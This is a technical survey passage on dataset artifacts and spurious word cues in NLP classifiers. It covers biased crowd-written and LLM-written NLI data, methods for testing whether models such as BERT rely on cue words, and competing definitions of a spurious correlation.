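Some of these cues are easy to remove. All 1,000 Lithuanian documents contained such a leak, and deleting the header reduced that number to 58. The program's accuracy on one of the Lithuanian tasks fell from 75 to 49 percent. In other courts' documents, the label's name is part of the main text, so removing it would mean rewriting the documents.

### A model of biased writing

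Gardner and colleagues base their one-sided test on a simple model of how a mild habit produces a detectable cue. A writer thinks of examples with two possible labels, and a given word is equally common with both. If an example pairs the word with the first label, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of a new one. The writer keeps all other examples.

Suppose 200 examples with the word come to mind, 100 for each label, and r is 0.2. The writer keeps all 100 with the second label but only 80 with the first. The second label's share of the word's occurrences is therefore 100/180, or about 0.556. In general, it is

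p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The replacements don't change this result, because they go through the same selection. The word's frequency doesn't affect it either. The share is one half when r = 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1, as with "nobody" in SNLI.

The share in an actual dataset varies around p by chance. If the word occurs n times, the variance of the share is p(1 − p)/n, which equals

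(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

The formula printed in *Competency Problems* mistakenly squares the whole fraction before dividing by n. As n grows, the variance shrinks towards zero but p stays the same. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore only makes the bias easier to detect and does not reduce it.

The z-statistic measures how far the share is from one half. Its expected value is approximately √n × r / (2 − r), so a word reaches Gardner and colleagues' threshold of 4.96 when n is about (4.96 × (2 − r) / r)².

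| Probability of discarding, r | Share the word tends towards | Occurrences needed for z = 4.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 37,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 37 |

With r = 0.2 and 2,000 occurrences, the word passes the test about half the time, because its observed share is as likely to fall below 0.556 as above it. With about 3,900 occurrences, it would almost certainly pass. If there are three labels and the writer discards the word with probability 0.2 under each of the other two, its share tends towards 1/2.6, or 0.385 instead of 0.333, and it needs about 2,100 occurrences to pass half the time.

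A larger dataset therefore has more words that pass the test. When Gardner and colleagues tested a random 24 percent of SNLI, they found far fewer. In the model, the correlation doesn't change with dataset size, so a small dataset from the same writers is just as biased. Ravuru and Srivastava nonetheless describe this work as showing that spurious correlations become more pronounced as datasets grow.

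Hiring more writers weakens word cues only if the writers' habits differ. If some avoid "for" in neutral sentences and others avoid it in contradictions, the effects partly cancel out. Habits that come from shared instructions or a shared culture do not cancel out.

Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people write this way. A worker who keeps adding "sleeping" to false statements skews the word just as much without discarding anything. They also assume that an unbiased dataset would have every word evenly split between the labels, which is reasonable for natural language inference but controversial for tasks such as sorting film reviews.

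### Text written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write examples instead of paying workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this avoids the cues. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results, using BERT and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence. They also checked 300 labels in each dataset by hand.

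| Writer of the hypotheses | BERT, hypothesis only | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% | 64% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 | 91% | 85% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 80% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, yet its hypotheses revealed the most about their labels. Checking labels therefore doesn't reveal this problem, because each example can be correct while the collection is repetitive. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92 percent of these occurrences are in contradictions, or about one for every three contradictions it wrote. In SNLI, the most frequent cue for contradiction, "sleeping", appears in only about 3 percent of the crowd workers' contradictions. A naive Bayes classifier using just ten words scored above 60 percent on each model's hypotheses, but on SNLI it barely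 did better than always guessing the most common label.

The models' hypotheses contain word cues similar to those in the workers' hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88 percent on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72 percent on SNLI's. Copying does not seem to explain this, since the models' hypotheses share few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premises and labels.

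The instructions are a more likely cause. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) note in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, a shorter version of the study, that many of the give-away words appear in the prompt. "There" occurs 16,707 times in Mistral's hypotheses, 99 percent in entailments, and "sitting" and "couch" are give-away words for its contradictions. All three words are in the example with the dogs, which makes it more plausible that the example influenced SNLI's human workers too.

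These models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used their output without any filtering. But a more recent dataset had an even stronger cue. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) collected examples of errors that language models make when they report the results of software tools. In one class of error, the response offers to do something that no available tool can do. To create these examples, they had language models add such an offer to a correct response. In 99 percent of the examples in this class, the response ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so anyone could have identified the class without knowing which tools were available.

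Ivanov and colleagues noticed this during a quality review. They replaced the phrase with others of similar meaning and added the same kinds of offer to correct responses, along with tools that could carry out the offers. They also found that responses with unsupported additions were systematically long and those with omissions were short. To balance this, they kept the text of these responses and changed the tool results, and sometimes the user's request, so that the text became correct.

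Model-written text does not always leave such an obvious trace. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) studied a dataset of multiple-choice questions for training language models. The right answers come from human-written texts, and a language model wrote all the wrong ones, so a model in training could learn to pick whichever answer looks human-written. Xin trained a classifier to find the right answers from five surface statistics that ignore meaning. It scored a right answer above a wrong one 56.2 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. For questions about computer code, where the wrong answers were copies of the right one with a single operator changed, the figure was 41.6 percent. Xin also found no sign that a model trained on the questions exploited the difference. But the five statistics do not cover individual words, so the wrong answers could still contain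 word cues that this classifier could not detect.

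## Checking whether a trained classifier relies on a word

A classifier given only the hypotheses gets about 70 percent of SNLI's labels right, so a model trained on whole pairs could ignore the premise and still do fairly well. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that these are two different models. The hypothesis-only model's score shows what information the dataset contains, not how the model trained on pairs uses it.

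Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person. Someone who sees only the hypotheses has to use the give-away words, but someone who sees the premises too may learn the task properly, even if those words are there.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether RoBERTa relies on the hypothesis alone, using 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, without changing the hypothesis. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa trained on whole pairs gave the new label about 73 percent of the time. They describe its accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, but their results include one clear exception, 42 percent accuracy on pairs changed from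 neutral to entailment.

Elazar and colleagues automated a similar test. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. The correct label is then almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its prediction. They ran such tests on ten datasets across four tasks and found that whether models ignored part of the input depended mainly on the dataset.

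Neither test rules out reliance on a particular word. A model can use the premise most of the time and still assign contradiction a higher probability whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping". The checks below test for this kind of effect, starting with the weakest check.

### Weights of a bag-of-words model

The easiest check is to train a linear classifier on the same data and look up the word's weight, as Wang and Culotta did for "Spielberg". A weight is more informative than a count because the classifier learns all its weights together. If reviews that mention Seagal are negative only as often as their other words predict, his name gets a weight near zero, however skewed its counts are.

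The weights of words that always occur together can be misleading. If "Steven" and "Seagal" never appeared apart, weights of −1.2 and 0 would give the same predictions as −0.6 and −0.6. The usual penalty on large weights favours the even split, so each word looks half as important as the full name.

The more serious weakness is that the linear classifier is again a different model from the one being checked. On Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten SNLI pairs, a bag-of-words model given both sentences had an accuracy of only 16 percent. The way they selected the pairs put that model at a disadvantage, but RoBERTa's much higher score still shows that two models can learn very different rules from the same data. A large weight in the linear classifier is therefore a reason to test a word on the model being checked, but that model may also rely on words with small weights.

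### Predictions on single words and stop words

A more direct check is to give the trained model the word by itself. Gardner and colleagues did this with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each word, they made two inputs, one with the word as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and one with an empty premise and the word as the hypothesis. They then averaged the probabilities the model gave to a class on the two inputs.

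They used words that occurred at least 20 times and assigned each to the class for which its z-statistic was highest. Within each class, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. They also tested entailment with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI.

| Dataset and class | Difference in average probability between high-z and low-z words |
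|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI, neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI, contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE, entailment | 2.2 points |

The high-z groups include very common words that are only slightly skewed, such as "for" and "to", so the results suggest that even a weak cue can affect a model. But the results are averages over 50 words, so they don't show which words had an effect. Gardner and colleagues think the gap is smaller on RTE because the dataset is much smaller. That is likely, since z-statistics grow with the amount of data, and the two groups of words would differ less in a small dataset. But the models for the two datasets were also different, which could explain part of the gap.

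Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the words in context. They chose this test because automatically swapping high-z words for low-z words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. Elazar and colleagues reject a similar test, which gives only the hypothesis to a model trained on pairs, because that input is unnatural too. If the model behaves oddly, nobody can tell whether the missing text or the strange format is responsible. The averaging may also hide some of the effect on SNLI, because each premise there comes with all three labels and a model has little reason to link a word in the premise with any of them.

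In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) used longer inputs of the same kind. They kept only the stop words (common words such as "and", "of" and "the") from each text and shuffled them. They first trained BERT on these scrambled texts to see how well stop words alone predict the class. All six datasets had two equally common classes, so guessing would be right half the time.

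| Dataset | Trained and tested on full text | Trained and tested on shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| SST (film reviews) | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Twitter (positive or negative emotion) | 98.4% | 57.8% |

On BoolQ, the full text added surprisingly little, less than four points. But some of the stop words carry meaning. The list comes from NLTK, a widely used software library, and includes "no", "not" and "too", which can help show whether a reviewer liked a film.

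To study an ordinary classifier, Liusie and colleagues tested BERT models trained on full IMDB reviews, using only shuffled stop words as input. The models were right 57.7 percent of the time, well below the 68.7 percent that BERT reached when trained on stop words. An ordinary BERT therefore seems to use only part of the available signal, although the strange inputs may also have lowered its score. A network with the same design but no pre-training scored 60.0 percent.

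They also tested the models on full texts from other sources. They ranked tweets by how closely their stop words matched those of positive IMDB reviews, then compared the models' predictions with the ranking. The predictions of the network without pre-training clearly followed the ranking, even though the ranking didn't match the true labels. BERT's predictions followed it only mildly. This test avoids unnatural inputs, but it shows only a correlation, because tweets with different stop words differ in other ways too.

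### Errors where the cue and the label disagree

If a model relies on "never" as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly predict contradiction more often for entailed and neutral pairs that contain "never" than for those that don't. This check uses real, unedited examples.

If r₁ and r₂ are the rates of such errors with and without the cue, and r is the rate for both groups together, the test statistic is

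z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. For 20 errors in 100 pairs with the cue and 80 in 1,000 pairs without it, the rates are 20 and 8 percent and z is about 4.0.

Ravuru and Srivastava report that their BERT models were right about 85 percent of the time on MNLI overall, but only 62 percent of the time on 87 neutral pairs with negation. RoBERTa was right on 71 percent of these pairs.

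A higher error rate does not prove that the cue causes the errors, because neutral pairs with negation could be harder for another reason, such as longer sentences or less reliable labels. The check also works worst for the strongest cues. Every SNLI pair whose hypothesis contains "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction, so SNLI has no pairs on which the phrase could lead a model to predict contradiction wrongly.

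### Salience scores

A salience method scores every token in a text by its importance to the model's prediction. There are several ways to calculate this score, and they start from the token's embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent it.

- **Gradient length** measures how fast the output changes when the numbers in a token's embedding change slightly. It squares these rates of change, adds them up and takes the square root.
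- **Gradient times input** multiplies each rate of change by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products.
- **Integrated Gradients** starts from a blank input, such as all zeros, and moves to the real text in small steps. It averages the rates of change along the way and multiplies them by the difference between the real and blank embeddings.
- **LIME** hides random sets of tokens, often thousands of times, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens were visible, and uses its weights as scores.

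These methods can give opposite results for the same word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. Someone who suspects that a BERT model relies on the names of film people could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

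To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues inserted tokens that did not occur in the original data into copies of real texts, and labeled each copy according to those tokens alone. In the simplest case, one token made the label positive and another made it negative. In a harder case, both tokens appeared and their order decided the label. The copies increased the size of each dataset by 20 percent.

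Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. On new texts containing the tokens, models trained with them were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50 percent of the time. A good salience method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table shows how often methods did so on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text in order.

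| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero start | 29% | 31% | 100% | 83% |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder-word start | 71% | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

For ordered pairs, the figure is the share of planted tokens that were among the top two. Gradient length was the best method for BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because it doesn't show which class a token favours. It was much worse for the LSTM, so a method that works on one kind of model can't be assumed to work on another.

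The planted cues were unusually easy to find because a complete cue always determined the label. A name like "Spielberg" is a weaker cue, and many other words also affect the prediction. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once and used only English texts with two classes.

Even when the method for computing salience scores is sound, the ranking alone cannot show that the top word has a large effect, because some token always ranks first, including in texts where no single word matters much.

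In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) called a prediction "shortcut-cued" when the tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores were also in the top 5 percent of words for the predicted class, ranked by local mutual information (LMI). By this definition, 89 percent of BERT's predictions on SST-2 were shortcut-cued.

That figure is hard to interpret. It counts "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, along with full stops and exclamation marks. LMI tends to score common words higher, so a few tokens picked at random from a sentence would probably often qualify. Bihani and Rayz also started Integrated Gradients from all zeros, the setting in which it found only 29 percent of the planted single tokens in BERT. They combined the numbers for each token differently, so that result may not carry over, but they did not test their version on known cues.

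### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit tests reliance directly by removing or adding the cue without changing the correct label. The effect is the average change in the predicted probability of a class over many texts.

Deleting a word to test whether a classifier relies on it can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it adds another word with its own effect. A fair test therefore needs a comparison, such as replacing one name with another that has no link to either class.

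Actors' names are convenient because they can be swapped without affecting the rest of a review. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted two names in about 0.3 percent of a set of shortened IMDB reviews, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on these reviews and tested it on reviews with different names inserted. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over four training runs.

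| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A name that contradicted the label reduced accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names were in 1 percent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review containing a name that contradicted its label.

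Much weaker cues also had an effect. In one test, each name occurred in 0.1 percent of the reviews, or about 25, and only 80 percent of those had the matching label. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the name contradicted the label. Such a name occurs about 20 times in one class and 5 times in the other, which gives a z-statistic of about 3.0, below the 4.96 that Gardner and colleagues required for SNLI. A model can therefore rely on a word that a strict test of the dataset would miss, which is another reason to keep the first list of suspect words long.

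### UNMASK

Names are easy to swap, but most cues are not, and writing edits by hand is slow. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, uses language models both to find possible cues and to write the edits. On MNLI it worked as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** The researchers drew 5,000 training pairs, with equal numbers from each class, and showed them to the language model GPT-4o in batches of 40, without labels. GPT-4o suggested up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each one as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any pair, such as "the hypothesis contains one of these negation words". This produced 625 patterns.
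2. **Repair and merge them.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty code. The system also merged near-duplicates, which left 172 patterns.
3. **Test them on the data.** The system applied Fisher's exact test to every combination of pattern and label in 70 percent of the pairs, with Benjamini and Hochberg's correction. Patterns also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Those that passed had to pass again on the other 30 percent. The system then ranked the survivors by odds ratio, frequency and predictive value, and kept the top ten.
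4. **Screen them on the model.** It compared error rates with and without each pattern, using the check for cases where cue and label disagree.
5. **Write the edits.** GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code from step 1 confirmed that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new pair without being told the intended answer, and the system accepted the edit only if the labels matched.
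6. **Measure the effect.** A pattern counted as exploited if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01 in a paired t-test. This test compares each pair with its own edited version.

The whole run cost about $10 in language model fees. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each, used the same edits every time, and got the same verdicts. The changes in the table are for BERT.

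| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability, in points | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Shared words are over half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Sentences share over 40% of all their words | entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
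| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | yes | no |
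| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

All ten patterns passed the screening in step 4 for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Either the screening produced false alarms or the edits missed some real reliance. Both models trained on the same pairs, so counts from the training data alone could not have revealed this difference.

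None of the patterns is a single word. Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but their results list that figure for a pattern covering 21 negation words, including "not" and "didn't". Their results therefore show that both models rely on negation in general, not on "never" in particular. The patterns also overlap. Three measure shared words, and any pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis also fits the general negation pattern.

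The last row is the most surprising, because the pattern with the highest odds ratio counted as unused by both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. That principle is right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the pattern is rare and the test had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for general negation. BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for general negation, and the pattern counted as unused only because the result wasn't statistically significant.

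The appendix gives the test's power as 0.34, meaning it had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. That figure fits a p-value threshold of 0.05, but the study used 0.01, which would lower the power to about 0.15. So we don't yet know whether BERT uses this pattern.

RoBERTa's other three negative results are more convincing. The average change was below 3 points for each pattern, and for "no" or "none" with "is" or "was" there was almost no sign of a change across 78 pairs.

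### Problems with the edits

An example in UNMASK's appendix shows how hard it is to remove a cue cleanly. The original hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal "may take the pagoda form because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o, which was instructed not to swap in synonyms, changed this to say that they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code treated the negation as removed because "cannot" wasn't on the list of negation words. If a model relies on negation in general, this edit leaves much of the cue in place, so the test underestimates the reliance.

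The same edit removed four of the ten patterns at once. When several patterns occur in one pair, UNMASK removes them together by default and counts any drop in probability towards each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured change as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. This is true only if edits remove the cues completely, which the edit in the pagoda example did not do.

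An edit can also make the correct label less certain. A person checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five had changed the meaning, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If a tenth of all edits did this, and BERT's probability for the correct label fell by 70 points on those, the average would fall by 7 points even if BERT did not rely on the pattern. Several of the drops in the table are about that size. The five cases were borderline, so the real effect is probably smaller.

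RoBERTa was tested on the same edits as BERT, and its probabilities barely changed for three of the patterns that BERT relied on. This is some evidence that the edits for those patterns left the labels correct, because otherwise RoBERTa's probabilities should have fallen too. There is no such comparison for the six patterns that affected both models. A second set of edits that rephrased the sentences but kept the pattern would have provided one.

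The system is also limited to patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses topics, style and meaning. The search is fairly stable. A rerun with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable language model, found the same three main kinds of cue: shared words, negation in the hypothesis, and length. Ravuru and Srivastava also use the confirmed patterns to retrain the MNLI models and apply parts of the system to toxic comments and human preferences between chatbot answers.

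### Why no sentiment words counted as exploited

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT models trained on SST-2 and IMDB. Every pattern it kept was a group of words or phrases, mostly expressing open praise or criticism, such as "superb, excellent, wonderful" or "bad, worst, terrible". The average odds ratio was about 5 on both datasets. Five of the ten groups on SST-2 and eight of the ten on IMDB occurred often enough to test with edits, and none counted as exploited. Removing them changed the predicted probability by 0.3 points on average on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

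Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result and see it as a sign that the method works, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. In the appendix, they also describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". This is a different claim, because a legitimate cue can still have a large effect on the model, and UNMASK is supposed to measure that effect.

The result seems to come at least partly from the method itself. An edited review has to keep its sentiment, so if GPT-4o removes "superb" from a positive review, it leaves the other praise in place and may add more. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for other praise. The instructions again forbid synonyms, but one, "cannot", still appeared in the MNLI edits. The appendix shows no edited reviews, and the human check covered only MNLI and toxic comments, so it isn't clear how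 often this happened in the reviews.

Measuring the change in probability makes a null result even more likely. For example, a linear classifier might give "masterpiece" a weight of 2 and a long, glowing review a total score of 8, which corresponds to a 99.97 percent probability of "positive". Removing "masterpiece" lowers the score to 6 and the probability to 99.75 percent. This classifier relies on the word by construction, but the drop of 0.2 points is far below the 3-point threshold. Measuring the change in the score, or log-odds, would avoid the problem.

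Another of their experiments suggests that BERT was not ignoring these words. When they used a method called LEACE to erase the information about the eight IMDB groups from BERT's internal representation of each review, accuracy fell from 92 to 72 percent. As they note, the erased information overlaps with the review's general sentiment, so the fall can't be attributed to these words alone.

One study found shortcuts behind 89 percent of BERT's predictions on SST-2, but it did not edit the text. Another allowed only edits that kept the sentiment and found no shortcuts among the words it could test. A better test of reliance on "superb" would replace it with a neutral word such as "long", even if that changes the correct label, and measure the change in the classifier's log-odds.

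### Interventions inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also change those instead of the text. Eshuijs and colleagues did this to find out how GPT-2 processed the planted names. They looked mainly at attention heads, small components that move information between token positions.

Researchers ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a random name. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the prediction changed. Changing a few attention heads in the late layers had most of the effect. The researchers also copied activations along the path from the early layers through these heads from reviews with the planted name into reviews with a random name. This reproduced more than half of the planted name's effect on accuracy.

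Contradictory names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when such heads were switched off. On reviews with their original names, switching off the heads changed accuracy by less than one point. This is good evidence that the names affected predictions mainly through these heads, and that the heads contributed little else to the task.

Eshuijs and colleagues used the finding to build a new salience method. For each important head, it multiplies the head's attention to a token by how strongly the information from that token favours one label. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME in their tests. Both the new method and LIME distinguished planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did, and the new method left a wider gap between the two groups' scores.

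The systematic tests of the method covered only names, where the cue sits in one place. A model that combines evidence from a whole sentence may store the result at the final full stop, and the method would then give the full stop a high score. Editing the text would quickly show whether the punctuation itself mattered.

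## When relying on a word is a shortcut

If removing "not" from a hypothesis changes a model's prediction, the model relies on the word. That isn't necessarily a fault, because removing "not" often changes the correct label too. Whether the reliance is a mistake depends on which cues a model should ignore, and researchers define those cues in several ways.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews the objections to spurious correlations in 287 papers. The most common, found in 44 percent of the papers, was that the correlations fail to hold on new data. Other objections were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (36 percent), that relying on it could do harm (28 percent), and that a person would not use it (18 percent). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4 percent used the definition from statistics, under which a correlation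 is spurious if it is not causal.

The more exact definitions differ on whether relying on a particular word is a shortcut. Four words illustrate the differences: "amazing" and "Spielberg" in film reviews, "pizza" in restaurant reviews, and "not" in almost any text.

### The competency view

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. For every word and every label,

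p(label | word) = 1 / number of labels

If a task is a competency problem, each word's occurrences are split evenly across the labels, with half in each class when there are two and a third under each label in NLI. Any word that predicts the label in a dataset for such a task is therefore a spurious cue, whatever the word means. This would make all four words spurious wherever they are more frequent under one label than another.

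Gardner and colleagues argue that negation or sarcasm can always change what a word contributes, so a competent reader gets the sentiment from the combination of words. In their view, a model that treats "amazing" alone as a sign of praise has learned something "extra-linguistic", namely how often reviewers use the word sincerely. That frequency can differ in another collection of reviews, and so can the writers' habits in the paper's sampling model.

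Anyone can apply this definition by counting, but Gardner and colleagues make an exception to it. They also examined the task of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase belongs to the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to the noun. Their features were pairs of a verb and a preposition. With "have" and "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, but they do not count this as an artifact because English grammar nearly determines the answer. The exception is sensible, but it requires knowledge of English, because counts alone cannot distinguish this pair from an artifact.

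In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise two objections to the competency view. The first uses a dataset of four texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so the dataset meets the definition. A model can still classify all four examples correctly by memorising the two-word phrases. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and would have no basis for labelling "good".

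Balancing the pairs as well would require longer negative texts that contain "very good", and the same problem would then arise with groups of three words. Once a dataset is balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text, a model can learn nothing from it. So balancing single words does not guarantee that a model has understood anything. This argument is weaker as an objection to the definition itself, because Gardner and colleagues want models to use combinations of words and admit that their choice of "simple feature" is somewhat arbitrary.

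The second objection is that readers need defaults because most texts leave a lot unsaid. If someone asks who the president of the United States is, the sensible answer is the current one, unless the context points to another year or to a television series. Similarly, if someone uses "amazing" to describe a film, with no sign of negation or sarcasm, the best guess is that they liked it. A model without such defaults would be worse at reading short, ordinary texts, and this objection seems decisive for a practical classifier.

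### The causal view

The causal view replaces counting with a question about what would happen if the word were different. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), states it formally. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's director, and let X(z) be the review as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

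f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. If Z is the director, the classifier must give the same output whether the review names Spielberg or anyone else.

This formula concerns the model's prediction, but we can ask the same question about the correct label. On the causal view, a cue is spurious if it correlates with the label but changing it would not change the correct label. By this test, "Spielberg" and "pizza" are spurious, while "amazing" and "not" are genuine because changing them often changes the correct label. In a dataset like SNLI, where workers received the label before they wrote the sentence, the "correct label" must mean the label a careful reader would give the changed text.

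Veitch and colleagues describe two ways a word can come to predict a label it has no effect on. One is a common cause, like the website that linked "movie" to praise in the earlier example. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then horror will look like a sign of quality. Both effects can change between datasets even when words keep the same meaning.

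Veitch and colleagues tested the consequences on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the suspected cue was the reviewer's sentiment, measured by the star rating. The researchers adjusted how many votes counted as "helpful" so that 30 percent of the favourable reviews and 70 percent of the unfavourable ones were labelled helpful. An ordinary BERT model trained on these data learned the connection and did worse than chance on test data where 80 percent of the favourable reviews were helpful. The researchers then added a penalty during training that pushed the predictions to be independent of the star rating. The penalised models did better on the shifted test data and somewhat worse on data like the training set.

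Veitch and colleagues show that a classifier that must ignore everything a cue influences can also miss information that would be useful in every setting. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A classifier that must ignore everything sentiment influences would have to ignore the added detail too.

### A toy grammar in which the two views disagree

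*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares the competency and causal views using an artificial language small enough that everything can be calculated. Each sentence has a dish, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza wasn't disappointing." The verb phrase and adjective together determine the sentiment, and the dish has no effect.

A number α, between −1 and 1, controls how the dish and the sentiment go together:

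| Dish | Sentiment | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | positive | (1 + α)/4 | 40% |
| sushi | negative | (1 + α)/4 | 40% |
| pizza | negative | (1 − α)/4 | 10% |
| sushi | positive | (1 − α)/4 | 10% |

If α is 0.6, half the sentences mention pizza and 80 percent of those are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged. A word can therefore strongly predict the label without influencing it.

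Two more numbers control negation. The first is the share of positive sentences that say it directly ("was delicious") instead of negating a bad word ("wasn't disappointing"). The second is the share of negative sentences that say it directly ("was disappointing") instead of negating a good word ("wasn't delicious"). Suppose the shares are 90 and 80 percent, which is roughly how people write, or that both are 50 percent:

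| Phrase | Sentiment | Direct speech common | Perfectly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 45% | 25% |
| wasn't disappointing | positive | 5% | 25% |
| was disappointing | negative | 40% | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 10% | 25% |

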